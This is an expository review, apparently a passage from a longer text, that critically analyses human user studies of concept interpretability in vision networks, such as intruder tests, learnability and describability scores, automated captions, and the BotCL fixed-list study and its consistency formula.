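adjusted score = (share correct − share expected from guessing) / (1 − share expected from guessing)

This is the share of questions that participants really solved, if they guessed evenly on the others.

| Study | Concepts | Participants | Correct | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
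| Ghorbani and colleagues | Discovered | 30 | 99% | 0.99 |
| Ghorbani and colleagues | Hand-labelled | 30 | 97% | 0.96 |
| Fel and colleagues | Discovered | 36 experts | 70.2% | 0.63 |
| Fel and colleagues | Discovered | 37 non-experts | 61.1% | 0.51 |
| Fel and colleagues | Sub-concepts | 36 experts | 74.8% | 0.69 |
| Fel and colleagues | Sub-concepts | 37 non-experts | 67.0% | 0.59 |

The improvement from concepts to sub-concepts is small. It was statistically significant for the non-experts (p = 0.043) but not for the experts (p = 0.18). The gap between the two studies is far larger, but it does not show that ACE finds better concepts than CRAFT.

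Fel and colleagues' other experiments suggest the opposite. They had people study a classifier's decisions together with explanations and then predict its decisions on new images. They divided these participants' accuracy by that of people who had seen no explanations, so a score above 1 means the explanations helped. ACE's concepts scored 1.15 for telling huskies from wolves, 1.05 for leaves and 0.78 for two species of fox. CRAFT's concepts, shown without heat maps, scored 1.38, 1.12 and 0.88. The groups were small, with 22 to 31 people each, and Fel and colleagues had developed CRAFT themselves. Even so, ACE's concepts were less useful than CRAFT's in all three cases, despite their near-perfect intruder score.

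The choice of intruder is the most obvious explanation for the gap, though the displays differ too. ACE cuts images along visible edges and shows the segments closest to the cluster's centre. A rectangular crop of a saw blade may well include part of the tree trunk, which makes an intruder showing a trunk harder to pick out. Separating these effects would require testing the same concepts with both kinds of intruder, which neither team did.

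Participants can also score lower with similar intruders because the two concepts are close, rather than because either is faulty. Chang and colleagues suspected this when one of their topic models did poorly in the intruder test despite predicting text well. The model was designed to find correlated topics, so an intruder might have come from a topic closely related to the one shown. ACE's ocean clusters would cause the same problem, since many participants could fail to pick out one wavy surface among five calm ones even though each cluster is coherent. But Ghorbani and colleagues' definition of coherency requires that a concept's examples differ from those of other concepts, and only intruders from similar concepts seriously test that requirement.

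In *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (2020), 157 participants saw an image with one region highlighted and matched it to one of five concepts, each represented by five images. All five concepts came from the same class, so the wrong answers were similar to the right one. Participants then described every concept in one or two words. For concepts found by clustering, which stood in for ACE, they matched 66.3, 44.8 and 78.6 percent correctly in three combinations of network and image collection. Guessing would give 20 percent. The researchers excluded anyone who scored below 20 percent, so the averages are slightly inflated.

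In the first combination, concepts from a different method, principal component analysis, reached only 37.8 percent on the matching task. Yet the names participants gave them were almost as similar to one another, with a numerical similarity of 0.52 against 0.56, and the difference was not statistically significant. The matching task therefore showed a difference between the methods that the names did not. The researchers still preferred free text to a list of labels, arguing that an uncertain participant would choose the closest label on a list, which could make a concept seem more interpretable than it is.

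## Testing a description on other people: learnability and describability

When 19 people call a cluster "person" and eight call it "face", counting the answers doesn't show which word would help someone else find more images from that cluster. Laina and colleagues similarly object that free names are subjective, even when averaged over several people, and that a naming test can't verify that a name is the most accurate one. They instead have participants learn a concept from examples or a description and then sort new images, which they can get right or wrong.

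### Two scores from the same task

For each task, the researchers draw ten random images from a discovered concept X. Call this set S. They also draw a pair p, made up of one further image from the concept and one image from outside it, called the negative. A coin toss, z, decides which of the two comes first. The participant, h, looks at the ten examples and picks the image in the pair that fits them better. Coherence is the average share of correct picks:

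coherence(X) = E[h(S, p) = z]

E stands for the average over many sets of examples, pairs and participants, where a correct pick counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Laina and colleagues also call this property learnability.

For the second score, a written description D replaces the ten examples, and the pairs stay the same:

describability(X, D) = E[h(D, p) = z]

Guessing gives 0.5 in both cases. Participants write nothing, so nobody has to decide whether "beak" and "bill" are the same answer. Participants also can't choose "none", so those who see no pattern have to guess, which pulls the score towards 0.5.

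### Clusters, purity and participants

The clusters came from two methods, SeLa and MoCo, which learned from the ImageNet photographs without labels. SeLa learns to represent images and assign them to clusters at the same time. MoCo only produces embeddings, so the researchers clustered these themselves. Each method gave 3,000 clusters.

To compare the clusters with ImageNet's own labels, Laina and colleagues calculated the purity of each one:

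purity(X) = 1 − H / log K

K is the number of ImageNet labels, 1,000, and H is the entropy of the labels in the cluster, a measure of how mixed they are. If all images share a label, H is 0 and the purity is 1. If the images are spread evenly over n labels, H is log n, so the purity is 0.90 for two labels, 0.67 for ten, about 0.50 for 32 and 0.33 for 100. A cluster of middling purity can therefore contain many different ImageNet labels.

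The researchers divided the range from 0.3 to 1 into seven bands and tested ten clusters per band for each method. Every cluster had 20 tasks, and three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk answered each task, giving 600 answers per band for each method. They also used twenty ImageNet classes as a check. All versions of the experiment together had 12,000 tasks and 36,000 answers.

Laina and colleagues report 25,829 participants, or about 1.4 answers each. That number is surprisingly large and might count some people more than once, but they don't explain how they counted. In the description tasks, they allowed each participant only one task per cluster per day, so that nobody could learn the cluster from the pairs.

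Since the test uses the same number of clusters from each band, the results don't show what share of all 3,000 clusters people can understand. Estimating that share would also require knowing how many of the 3,000 fall into each band.

### Ten examples against one description

The ImageNet classes had a coherence of 99.0 percent and, with the class name as the description, a describability of 95.6 percent. Out of 1,200 answers in each test, participants got about 12 wrong with the examples and 53 with the names. A class name can be more ambiguous than ten pictures of the class. For example, one of the 20 classes is "admiral", which in ImageNet is a butterfly. Laina and colleagues don't give results for single classes, so it is unclear whether the extra mistakes occurred there.

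For the discovered clusters, these are the percentages of correct answers after ten examples and after a description written by a person:

| Purity | SeLa, examples | SeLa, description | MoCo, examples | MoCo, description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.4 | 71.8 | 84.2 | 89.8 | 78.3 |
| 0.4–0.5 | 94.2 | 95.3 | 93.8 | 95.0 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 97.2 | 94.3 | 96.5 | 96.5 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 99.7 | 97.0 | 98.8 | 96.3 |
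| 0.7–0.8 | 98.0 | 95.8 | 100.0 | 98.0 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 99.8 | 99.0 | 99.5 | 97.8 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 98.5 |

Above a purity of 0.4, replacing ten images with a short text changes the score by less than three percentage points. In the lowest purity band, it raises the score for SeLa by 12.4 points and lowers it for MoCo by 11.5.

The gain is the more surprising of the two, because one would expect a summary to contain less information than the images. Laina and colleagues explain it by pointing to clusters that a description such as "low quality photo" conveys better than a few examples do. Many of the least pure clusters consist of blurry or grainy images. Someone who sees ten blurry photographs of ten different things will probably look for a common subject and find none. Someone who has read the description knows to ignore the subject and look at the quality, which makes the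 pair easy.

In a naming test, a participant looking for a common subject would presumably answer "no common pattern" for such a cluster, and the researchers would count it as uninterpretable. Yet people can use the concept once they are told what it is. Low coherence can therefore mean that a pattern exists but ten examples didn't make it obvious.

MoCo's loss fits the more ordinary explanation that a description may cover only part of a loosely related cluster. But these results don't establish that SeLa's impure clusters are easier to describe than MoCo's, because each figure comes from ten clusters, and a few unusual ones could move it by several points. The published confidence intervals (about 2.5 to 3.7 points either way in this band) treat the 600 answers as independent, so they understate how much another ten clusters might differ.

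### Why an existing label set is a poor judge

Between purities of 0.5 and 0.8, coherence never falls below 96.5 percent. Their ImageNet labels would make these clusters look mixed, but participants could easily tell what belonged.

One SeLa cluster shows babies. Its most frequent ImageNet label is "bassinet", a small bed for a baby, because the labels don't cover everything in the photographs. The cluster has only middling purity when measured by these labels, but participants did well on it both with examples and with a description.

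The labels can also hide differences that people notice. SeLa put portraits of snow leopards and pictures of their whole bodies in separate clusters, and did the same with indoor and beach volleyball, although ImageNet has one label for each pair. A purity of 1 would show that both leopard clusters contain only snow leopards, but not what distinguishes the two clusters.

The two methods' clusters also resembled each other more than they resembled the ImageNet classes. On a similarity score adjusted for chance, where 100 means identical groupings, SeLa and MoCo scored 44.0, SeLa and ImageNet 40.7, and MoCo and ImageNet 37.3. The difference remained when the researchers gave MoCo only 1,000 clusters, the number of ImageNet classes. The two methods would be unlikely to share departures from the labels if those departures were noise.

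However, some clusters of middling purity don't contain a concept that ImageNet lacks. Both methods tended to group dogs by fur, colour, surroundings and pose instead of breed. ImageNet labels many breeds separately, so a cluster of dogs on grass has low purity, but participants only need to recognise a dog to choose correctly against most other images. The labels are a poor measure of learnability here too, but only because they are finer than the cluster.

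### When the wrong image comes from a similar cluster

In the tasks so far, the negative was a random image from outside the cluster. A reviewer of the paper by Laina and colleagues suspected that this made the tasks too easy, so the researchers added a harder version. They averaged the embeddings of all images in each cluster and took the negative, called a hard negative, from the cluster whose average was closest to the original cluster's.

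The table compares the two versions for the lowest band, a middle band and the highest band. Krippendorff's alpha measures how much the three people who did the same task agreed on which image to choose.

| Clusters | Random negatives | Alpha | Hard negatives | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeLa, 0.3–0.4 | 71.8% | 0.33 | 55.3% | 0.07 |
| SeLa, 0.5–0.6 | 97.2% | 0.95 | 71.8% | 0.31 |
| SeLa, 0.9–1.0 | 98.8% | 0.98 | 72.2% | 0.37 |
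| MoCo, 0.3–0.4 | 89.8% | 0.80 | 56.8% | 0.09 |
| MoCo, 0.5–0.6 | 96.5% | 0.93 | 62.5% | 0.26 |
| MoCo, 0.9–1.0 | 99.2% | 0.99 | 74.8% | 0.52 |

Across all bands, coherence with hard negatives lies between 55.3 and 74.8 percent. After correction for guessing, this means participants solved between about a tenth and a half of the tasks. Accuracy was much lower than with random negatives for the same clusters, and agreement also fell.

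Laina and colleagues argue in their appendix that this score alone is not a good indicator of coherence either. Both methods produce three times as many clusters as ImageNet has labels, so they probably split some concepts into several clusters. The hard negative may then show the same concept as the examples. If the examples show zebras and the negative comes from a neighboring cluster of zebras, participants who have understood "zebra" can only guess.

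The alpha for MoCo's purest clusters supports this explanation. If half the tasks were obvious to everyone and participants guessed on the other half, accuracy would be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Two people would disagree on a quarter of all tasks. The disagreement expected by chance is about a half, because the coin toss balances the two possible answers, so alpha would be 1 − 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. The actual accuracy was 74.8 percent and the actual alpha was 0.52. If all tasks had been equally difficult, that accuracy would give an alpha of only about 0.25. Other mixtures could also produce these numbers, but the tasks clearly varied a lot in difficulty.

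Random negatives therefore test whether people can recognise the general kind of image in a cluster, and hard negatives test whether they can tell where the algorithm drew the cluster's boundaries. A cluster can pass the first test and fail the second. Passing the first is enough to support the claim that the model has a group for dogs, but the claim that it treats some dogs differently from others needs the second. Taking negatives from clusters at several distances and reporting where accuracy begins to fall could have been more informative.

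### Descriptions written by software

Writing a description for each of 3,000 clusters by hand is slow, so Laina and colleagues automated it. A captioning model wrote a caption for every image. Another model converted the captions into lists of numbers, which made it possible to calculate a distance between any two. For each cluster, the program then chose the caption s with the lowest value of

(average distance from s to the cluster's other captions) − (average distance from s to the captions of all other clusters)

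The first part rewards captions that are typical of the cluster, and the second penalises captions that would fit many clusters, such as "organism".

The chosen captions worked almost as well as the human descriptions. For SeLa, participants averaged 93.3 percent correct over the seven bands with the captions and 94.9 percent with the human descriptions. For MoCo, they averaged 93.9 and 94.3 percent. The gap was again widest in the lowest band, where the human descriptions were better for SeLa (84.2 percent against 78.7) and the captions were better for MoCo (83.7 against 78.3).

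The captions are less specific than those scores suggest. The 3,000 SeLa clusters received only 2,136 different captions, and the 3,000 MoCo clusters only 2,070. 36 of the MoCo clusters shared the caption "Biological species perched on a branch", and 18 of the SeLa clusters shared the nonsensical "a dog in a dog". Readers can't use a shared caption to tell those 18 clusters apart, but they can still score well with it when the negatives are random, because a reader who picks the image with a dog will usually be right.

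Reviewers of Laina and colleagues' paper raised a related problem. One wrote that a caption might name the wrong food and still lead participants to the right answer if the negative image showed a car, because participants would themselves generalize from that food to food in general. When people rated the captions directly, some captions received low ratings even for highly coherent clusters, because the captioning model couldn't identify fine-grained categories.

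A further check, without participants, shows that choosing correctly between two images is much easier than identifying the exact cluster. The researchers entered each caption into an image search engine, took ten of the results, and used SeLa to assign them to clusters. When they compared an image with one found for a different cluster, SeLa selected the right one 91.2 percent of the time. But it assigned only 7.9 percent of the images to the correct cluster. For the clusters used in the human experiments, this figure was 12.6 percent with captions and 18.4 percent with human descriptions.

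These percentages are far above the chance rate of one in 3,000, and some of the errors must come from near-duplicate clusters. Still, SeLa assigned most of the images that matched a description to other clusters. The description captured the general subject but missed whatever SeLa used to separate the cluster from others.

### What a high or low describability can hide

A vague description can score very well. For example, group 14, the crops of bird heads, could be described as "bird". If one in twenty negatives shows a bird, the reader can answer 95 percent of the pairs correctly from the description and has to guess on the rest, so describability is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 97.5 percent. If all negatives show other parts of birds, describability drops to 50 percent, whereas "a bird's head" would score well in both cases. A vague description lowers describability only when the negatives also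 fit it, and Laina and colleagues did not test descriptions with such hard negatives.

Another reviewer objected that some descriptions contain the class name, as in "a close up of a snow leopard", and so give the answer away. This is less of a problem for a study of interpretability than for a study of visual explanations, since interpretability researchers want to know whether a familiar word is enough to do the task. But it limits what the score means, because anyone who knows what a snow leopard looks like can do the task, while the description would teach very little to someone who doesn't. Clusters of rare birds or medical images would be a harder test, because many participants would know neither the names nor the features to look for.

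Laina and colleagues collected the human descriptions "manually" and in one place call them "manual/expert descriptions". They don't state who wrote them, how many people were involved, or how many images the writers had seen. If the researchers wrote the descriptions themselves after studying the clusters at length, the results show that an expert can find words that other people can use, but not that an ordinary participant would find those words.

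The objection that naming is subjective therefore still applies to the first half of the process. One writer might call a cluster "babies" and another might call it "nurseries". The test could show which description works better, but not when each cluster has only one human description. Such a comparison would be an improvement on counting votes.

A low score is also hard to interpret, because either the concept or the description may be at fault: the concept may be incoherent, or the description may be bad. Laina and colleagues acknowledge this and use human descriptions as a baseline. If the software's description scores low where a person's scores high, the software's description is at fault. This comparison works only if the person's description is about as good as possible. In MoCo's lowest band it evidently wasn't, since the automatic captions scored five points higher.

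Subtracting describability from coherence doesn't separate the two causes either, because ten examples also convey a concept imperfectly and a good description can do better, as with "low quality photo". Researchers could at least collect several independently written descriptions per cluster and see whether any worked. If only one of ten worked, the concept would be describable but hard to name. If all ten failed, the cluster itself would more likely be the cause.

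### Replacing participants with labels

Two of the researchers returned to the problem with a method that needs no participants. Laina, Asano and Vedaldi (2022), in *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing*, measure how well an image's labels predict its cluster. The usual test, linear probing, works in the opposite direction, using a simple model to predict a label from the embedding.

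They used ImageNet's labels and added others with the help of classifiers trained to recognise objects, scenes, materials and textures. They then grouped the embeddings into 1,000 clusters and trained a simple model to predict the cluster from all of an image's labels at once. The score is based on mutual information:

I = H(cluster) − H(cluster | labels)

The first term is the uncertainty about an image's cluster before knowing its labels, and the second is the uncertainty that remains after. The score is high when the labels leave little doubt about the cluster.

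This method can detect combinations that no single label captures, such as "person playing the French horn." Two clusters might both contain French horns, so their ImageNet label can't distinguish them. When the researchers added object labels, the model could tell the clusters apart because one also showed people.

The results support the earlier argument against relying on ImageNet labels more strongly for the first version of MoCo than for the third. For the first version, the normalised score with ImageNet labels was 47.7 out of 100, and adding labels for materials raised it by 2.9 points. For the third, the ImageNet score was 67.7, and adding materials raised it by only 0.2. The newer network's clusters matched ImageNet's classes more closely, although it had never seen the labels, so judging the clusters by those labels would have missed less.

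The method's rankings don't fully match those of the participants in the 2020 experiments. With the full set of labels, SeLa's first version scored 59.9 and MoCo's scored 55.9, whereas participants had found the two methods about equally coherent, with MoCo ahead in the lowest band. The clusters were different, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but they also provide no evidence that the score can replace human judgment.

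In effect, Laina and colleagues had software describe clusters using a very large controlled vocabulary. Any such vocabulary can miss a concept it has no label for, though combining labels makes this less likely. A high score means only that some weighted combination of labels predicts the cluster. Testing whether a person would recognise that combination would require an experiment like the one in 2020.

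### Later tests of the same idea

Researchers have since applied similar choice tasks to single network units. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), participants saw nine reference images for a unit, and three people answered each task, as in the study by Laina and colleagues. But the references were the images that activated the unit most instead of random ones, and the image to recognise ranked just below them, which probably makes the task easier.

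Cost is one reason to automate such tests. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) puts the cost of that human study at $12,000 and replaces the participants with a program that checks which of two images is more similar to any of the reference images. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) scores how similar a unit's top images are and compares the scores with human answers to 1,000 questions. Both methods approximate coherence, but neither tests whether people could describe what the images share.

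Chiaburu and colleagues came closer to testing descriptions in 2026 with their "branches" and "water" features. Participants saw five images and rated 16 patches in each of ten others as low, medium or high. The two features alone took 25 minutes on average. However, the same person wrote the description and made the predictions, so they could rely on details they remembered from the images but had left out of the description. Twenty-one people began the experiment, and the researchers removed the answers of those whose descriptions of both features were missing or very unspecific. This excluded some of the people who had failed to describe the features.

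*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) had a better design for comparing names. Nine people named concepts based on lists of words that were unusually common in the associated texts, giving 303 names for 100 concepts. In a second round, eight people rated five names for each of 34 concepts without knowing where the names came from, and nobody rated a name they had written. Of the five names, one was written by a language model, two were written by people, and two belonged to similar concepts.

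Comparing a name with those of similar concepts serves the same purpose as using hard negatives for images, because a vague name that also fits the neighbouring concepts gains no advantage over their names. However, the participants only rated the names and didn't have to use them. The two designs could be combined for images by having one group write the names and another use them to choose between images from neighbouring clusters.

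## Choosing from a fixed list with "None of them": the BotCL study

In the ACE study, the measured agreement depended on whether someone counted "person" and "face" as the same answer. A fixed list removes that decision, because two participants either pick the same entry or don't. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification*, used such a list to test the concepts of their network, BotCL (Bottleneck Concept Learner). They did so because written descriptions would have been hard to compare, according to the *Supplementary Materials of Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* (2023).

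BotCL learns concepts while it learns to classify images. For each concept, it learns a list of numbers, called a prototype, and compares it with the features at every position in an image. This produces an attention map, a heat map of where the concept appears. BotCL adds up the map's values and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. These numbers, one per concept, form the network's concept layer and are the classifier's only input. Training rewards correct classification, similar features within a concept, and different features between concepts. BotCL is also trained to redraw handwritten digits from their concept numbers, and to give photographs of the same class similar concept numbers. It classified 74.0 percent of bird photographs correctly, compared with 73.1 percent for a similar network without a concept layer.

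The training objective measures similarity in the network's features. The user study tested whether people also see one thing in each concept and different things in different concepts.

### The two lists

Wang and colleagues ran the study on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CUB200, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. BotCL had 20 concepts for each. Only eight of the digit concepts ever became active, so participants saw those eight and all 20 bird concepts, which BotCL had learned from 50 of the species. Unlike the ACE experiments, this study involved no unexplained selection of concepts.

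The participants were Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, 20 for each digit concept and 30 for each bird concept. They looked at the images that activated a concept most strongly, shown with their attention maps, and selected the phrases that best described the highlighted regions.

| Images | Group | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Position | upper, middle, lower |
| MNIST | Shape | end of a vertical line, end of a slanted vertical line, horizontal line, curve, right-open curve, circle, white-black-white pattern, edge around a curve or line |
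| CUB200 | Body part | head, beak, neck, breast, back, wing, tail, leg, "crawl" (presumably claw) |
| CUB200 | Colour | black, white, grey, brown, beige, red, yellow, green, blue, colourful |
| CUB200 | Texture | striped, spotted |
| CUB200 | Action | flying, perching, climbing, swimming |
| CUB200 | Background | sky, tree, grass, land, sea |

For a digit concept, participants combined a position with a shape, such as "lower" and "circle". They could give two pairs because some concepts covered two separate parts of a digit. For a bird concept, they were supposed to choose one entry from each of the five groups.

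Participants could also answer "None of them" if they found no consistent concept in the images. But that wording fits someone who sees a pattern that isn't on the list, too, such as a gap in the digit. Wang and colleagues suggest that one of BotCL's concepts may respond to such a gap, where the stroke that would complete a circle is missing.

### Three measures and two controls

The discovery rate is the share of answers other than "None of them". The main paper briefly defines consistency as pairwise agreement, counting only exact matches. For the third measure, Wang and colleagues count how often participants chose each entry for each concept, calculate the mutual information between the counts for every pair of concepts, and average the results. A high value is meant to show that participants gave similar answers for different concepts, so lower is better.

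The researchers made two kinds of artificial concept for comparison with BotCL. For the annotated concepts, they chose entries from their own list, found ten images that fitted, and marked the matching region in each. For the random concepts, they chose ten images at random and put random highlights on them.

These are the averages, with standard deviations in brackets:

| Images | Measure | BotCL | Annotated | Random |
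|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Discovery rate | 0.825 (0.288) | 1.000 (0.000) | 0.122 (0.070) |
| MNIST | Consistency | 0.581 (0.274) | 0.838 (0.150) | 0.163 (0.074) |
| MNIST | Mutual information | 0.199 (0.072) | 0.071 (0.047) | 0.438 (0.039) |
| CUB200 | Discovery rate | 0.874 (0.156) | 0.949 (0.115) | 0.212 (0.081) |
| CUB200 | Consistency | 0.530 (0.116) | 0.595 (0.113) | 0.198 (0.039) |
| CUB200 | Mutual information | 0.549 (0.036) | 0.512 (0.034) | 0.574 (0.031) |

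Some answers were probably lost or excluded, because twenty bird concepts with 30 participants each would give 600 answers, and no whole number of answers out of 600 gives a rate of 0.874 or 0.949.

Wang and colleagues conclude that BotCL comes close to the manual annotation on all three measures. One can check this by placing BotCL on a scale from 0, the score of the random concepts, to 1, the score of the annotated ones:

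| Measure | MNIST | CUB200 |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery rate | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Consistency | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Mutual information | 0.65 | 0.40 |

The conclusion holds well for the discovery rate and for the consistency of the bird concepts. It doesn't hold for how distinct the bird concepts are, because BotCL scores closer to the random scribbles than to the annotated concepts. But this measure barely separates those two baselines on the bird images, where they differ by only 0.062. The list is one likely reason. Participants' answers for BotCL's bird concepts concentrated on a few entries, such as "wing", "leg", "black" and "perching". If people choose "black" and "perching" for both a tail and a wing, the counts for the two concepts will look similar even if everyone can see the difference.

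The fifth digit concept scored lowest for a simpler reason. Most participants chose "None of them" because, according to the researchers, its highlights were too faint to notice. If it were excluded, the discovery rate for the remaining seven would be between 0.87 and 0.94. A "None of them" answer from someone who can't see the highlights doesn't show whether the concept makes sense, but it still lowers BotCL's score.

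### Why people label scribbles

For the random bird concepts, 21.2 percent of the answers (about 127 of 600) named something, although nothing connected the highlighted regions. For the digits, the figure was 12.2 percent.

Careless clicking could explain part of this, but people answering carefully could also have chosen a label. A random highlight on a photograph of a bird often lands on the bird, and several of the ten may happen to cover a wing. "Perching" and "tree" can fit most of the photographs wherever the highlight is. The digit list has no entries like these, because a position and a shape both have to fit the highlighted spot, which may be why fewer people found a label for the digits.

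The figure is best treated as a false-alarm rate for the whole procedure, including the images, the list and the workers. It can replace the chance level in the adjustment for guessing used with the intruder tests. This lowers BotCL's rate for the birds from 0.874 to 0.84, the rate for annotated bird concepts from 0.949 to 0.94, and the rate for the digit concepts from 0.825 to 0.80. The correction is small for concepts that nearly everyone can label, but it would lower a discovery rate of 0.40 to 0.24.

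The adjustment assumes that people who recognize nothing in a BotCL concept label it as often as they label scribbles. They may label it more often, because BotCL's highlights look less arbitrary. The researchers also collected the answers for both controls, the annotated concepts and the scribbles, in an extra round. If participants in that round saw the two side by side, the contrast could have made "None of them" easier to choose for the scribbles than for a doubtful BotCL concept.

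A better control would have kept BotCL's own top-activating images and moved only the highlights. The main paper describes scribbling on "the same images", but the supplement describes images drawn at random. Almost anyone would choose "black" for ten photographs of the same black bird, even without an attention map. If the control used random images, it can't show how many people would have found a label for BotCL's images without the map.

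### Do two "None" answers count as agreement?

Consistency is harder to interpret than the discovery rate because its meaning depends on how "None of them" answers are counted. Two people who both choose "None of them" have given the same answer without agreeing on what the concept is.

The random digit concepts can help answer this, because 87.8 percent of the answers for them were "None of them". Two people would both choose it about 0.878² = 77 percent of the time. If those pairs counted as ordinary matches, consistency would be at least 0.77. If they counted as mismatches, it could not exceed about 0.014, since few pairs would consist of two labels. The published value is 0.163, so neither rule can be right.

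It is unlikely that Wang and colleagues left the "None" answers out and compared only the labels. That rule could produce a value of 0.163, but the scores would vary widely from one concept to the next, whereas the published standard deviation is 0.074. On average only 2.4 of 20 people labelled a random digit concept. If three people labelled a concept, there would be three pairs to compare, so its consistency could only be 0, 0.33 or 1.

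The formula in the supplement points to a different rule. It adds up the share of matching pairs for each group of entries g, after multiplying it by two factors:

consistency = Σ w(g) × r(g) × (matching pairs / all pairs)

The weight w(g) gives more influence to groups that participants used more often. The digits have only one group, made up of the 3 × 8 = 24 combinations of position and shape. The other factor, r(g), is a discount for "None of them":

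r(g) = 1 − (pairs in which neither person chose "None of them") / (all pairs)

This formula can't be correct as printed. Nobody chose "None of them" for the annotated digits, so the fraction would be 1 and the discount factor and consistency would both be 0, but the published consistency is 0.838.

The formula works if the fraction contains the pairs in which both people chose "None of them". For the annotated digits, the factor is then 1 and nothing changes. For the random digits, it is about 1 − 0.77 = 0.23, and the consistency comes to roughly 0.23 × 0.77 = 0.18. Allowing for the different none rates of the eight concepts lowers this to 0.16. The table compares the result with the published values for both collections:

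| Random concepts | Expected consistency | Published | Expected standard deviation | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.16 | 0.163 | 0.07 | 0.074 |
| CUB200 | 0.22 | 0.198 | 0.04 | 0.039 |

"None" answers most likely count toward the consistency score, but with reduced weight. The calculation uses only the discovery rates, their standard deviations and the number of participants, so four values this close are good evidence. This is still an inference, and the exact weights for the birds are unknown.

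Almost all of the random concepts' 0.163 therefore comes from people agreeing that there was nothing to see, and very little from people giving the scribbles the same label. Because of the discount, a concept can also score higher when some participants pick labels that nobody else picks than when everyone chooses "None of them". If a share q of the pairs consists of two "None" answers and no labels match, the score is q × (1 − q), which is 0 when everyone chooses "None of them" and rises to 0.25 when about 71 percent do.

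### How often two people choose the same label

If consistency covered only the people who chose a label, multiplying it by the square of the discovery rate would estimate the chance that two people both name a concept and agree on the name. This gives 0.825² × 0.581 = 0.40 for BotCL's digits and 1² × 0.838 = 0.84 for the annotated ones.

Under the more likely rule, the figure of 0.40 is too low. A pair with one label and one "None" already counts as a mismatch, so squaring the discovery rate would penalise BotCL twice. Let m be the share of pairs that chose the same label. The consistency of a digit concept is then

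(1 − q) × (q + m) = m + q × (1 − q − m)

The last term can't be negative, so m can't exceed the consistency. For BotCL's digits, the average chance of naming and agreeing is therefore at most 0.58. If the faint fifth concept accounts for most of the "None" answers, as the standard deviation of 0.288 suggests, the chance is about 0.56. The gap to the annotated digits is still large, but closer to 0.28 than to 0.44.

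No such estimate is possible for the birds, because consistency is calculated differently. Two descriptions of a digit match only if they give the same position and the same shape, so "upper circle" and "middle circle" count as disagreement. For the birds, the formula compares each group separately and averages the results, so two people who choose "head, black" and "head, brown" agree on one group out of two. If each of five groups matched 53 percent of the time, independently of the others, two people would give the same complete description only 4 percent of the time (0.53⁵).

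The chance levels also differ. Two people choosing at random would pick the same digit combination 1 time in 24, or 4 percent of the time. With the bird list, they would match half the time on textures, a quarter of the time on actions and a fifth of the time on backgrounds, and 23 percent of the time overall if they used all five groups equally. The two BotCL scores are close, at 0.581 and 0.530, but the digit score is much further above chance. Krippendorff's alpha would have corrected for chance agreement.

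It's also unclear whether participants answered in every group. The instructions required them to, but then every group would have been used equally often and the weights would have no purpose. If people could skip a group, the score also depends on whether two blanks count as a match, which the formula doesn't specify.

For digits with two highlighted parts, the result depends on how one compares a person who chose two labels with a person who chose one. The formula allows only one answer per participant and group. Take the concept that the supplement uses as its example, with a horizontal line at the top of the digit and a curve at the bottom. Suppose 10 of 20 participants choose both, five choose only the line and five only the curve. They form 190 pairs:

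| Rule | Matching pairs | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Both people chose exactly the same labels | 65 | 0.34 |
| Half a match if one person chose both and the other chose one | 115 | 0.61 |
| Any label in common | 165 | 0.87 |

The main paper's definition, "exact matches", suggests the strictest rule. If Wang and colleagues applied it, people who correctly reported only one of the two highlights lowered the score. So even with a fixed list, researchers still have to decide what counts as the same answer, though the decision is about incomplete answers rather than synonyms.

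### Who writes the list

Wang and colleagues built the network and wrote both lists. They evidently knew its concepts when they designed the questionnaire, since they allowed two answers per digit after noticing that some concepts covered two parts. Entries like "white-black-white pattern" and "end of a slanted vertical line" look like descriptions of what BotCL had found, since most people would not come up with these phrases for a handwritten 7. For one concept, most participants chose "lower" together with the end of a slanted vertical line.

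A list made this way tests whether participants recognise the researchers' interpretation, which is easier than coming up with it. Using the same list for a different network would be unfair, because nobody had that network's concepts in mind when writing the list.

The annotated concepts fit the list even better. The researchers chose an entry first and then looked for images to match it, so every annotated concept has a label on the list. The supplement describes the scores for these concepts as a kind of upper limit. If so, the limit for the birds is low, with a consistency of only 0.595 for regions such as a tail or a wing. People who agreed on "tail" may have differed on its colour, or on whether the bird was perching or climbing.

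The BotCL vocabulary leaves out the crown, forehead, nape, throat, belly and eyes, which are all among the 15 bird parts annotated in CUB200. Mazini Rodrigues, Boutry and Najman (2023) list all 15 in *Unsupervised discovery of Interpretable Visual Concepts*. A participant who sees a highlight on the throat therefore has to choose "neck", "head", "breast" or "None of them".

Missing labels can also make answers agree. If one concept responds to eyes and another to crowns, participants can only answer "head" for both, just as one-word answers could hide the difference between ACE's ocean clusters. Similarly, the texture group includes "striped" and "spotted" but no word for plain feathers. Participants who literally followed the instruction to answer in every group would have had to pick a pattern for a plain black wing.

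Adding more entries doesn't fully solve the problem, because entries can overlap. The digit list contains both "curve" and "right-open curve", so two participants looking at the same right-open curve can choose different entries and both be right, but the score counts them as disagreeing. The researchers could have found missing and overlapping entries by first asking a few people to describe the images in their own words. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* later tested BotCL's concepts with free naming, which doesn't use a list.

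### A checklist of 13 animal parts

Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues used a simpler list for two networks they had trained to tell cats from dogs. Their method clusters the feature maps of a network's last convolutional layer, which record how strongly each unit responds at each position. Two maps go in the same cluster if they show responses in similar places across a set of 512 images. To display a cluster, the method covers parts of an image one at a time and measures how far the image moves in a ranking of all images of its class. The parts that move it furthest appear brighter.

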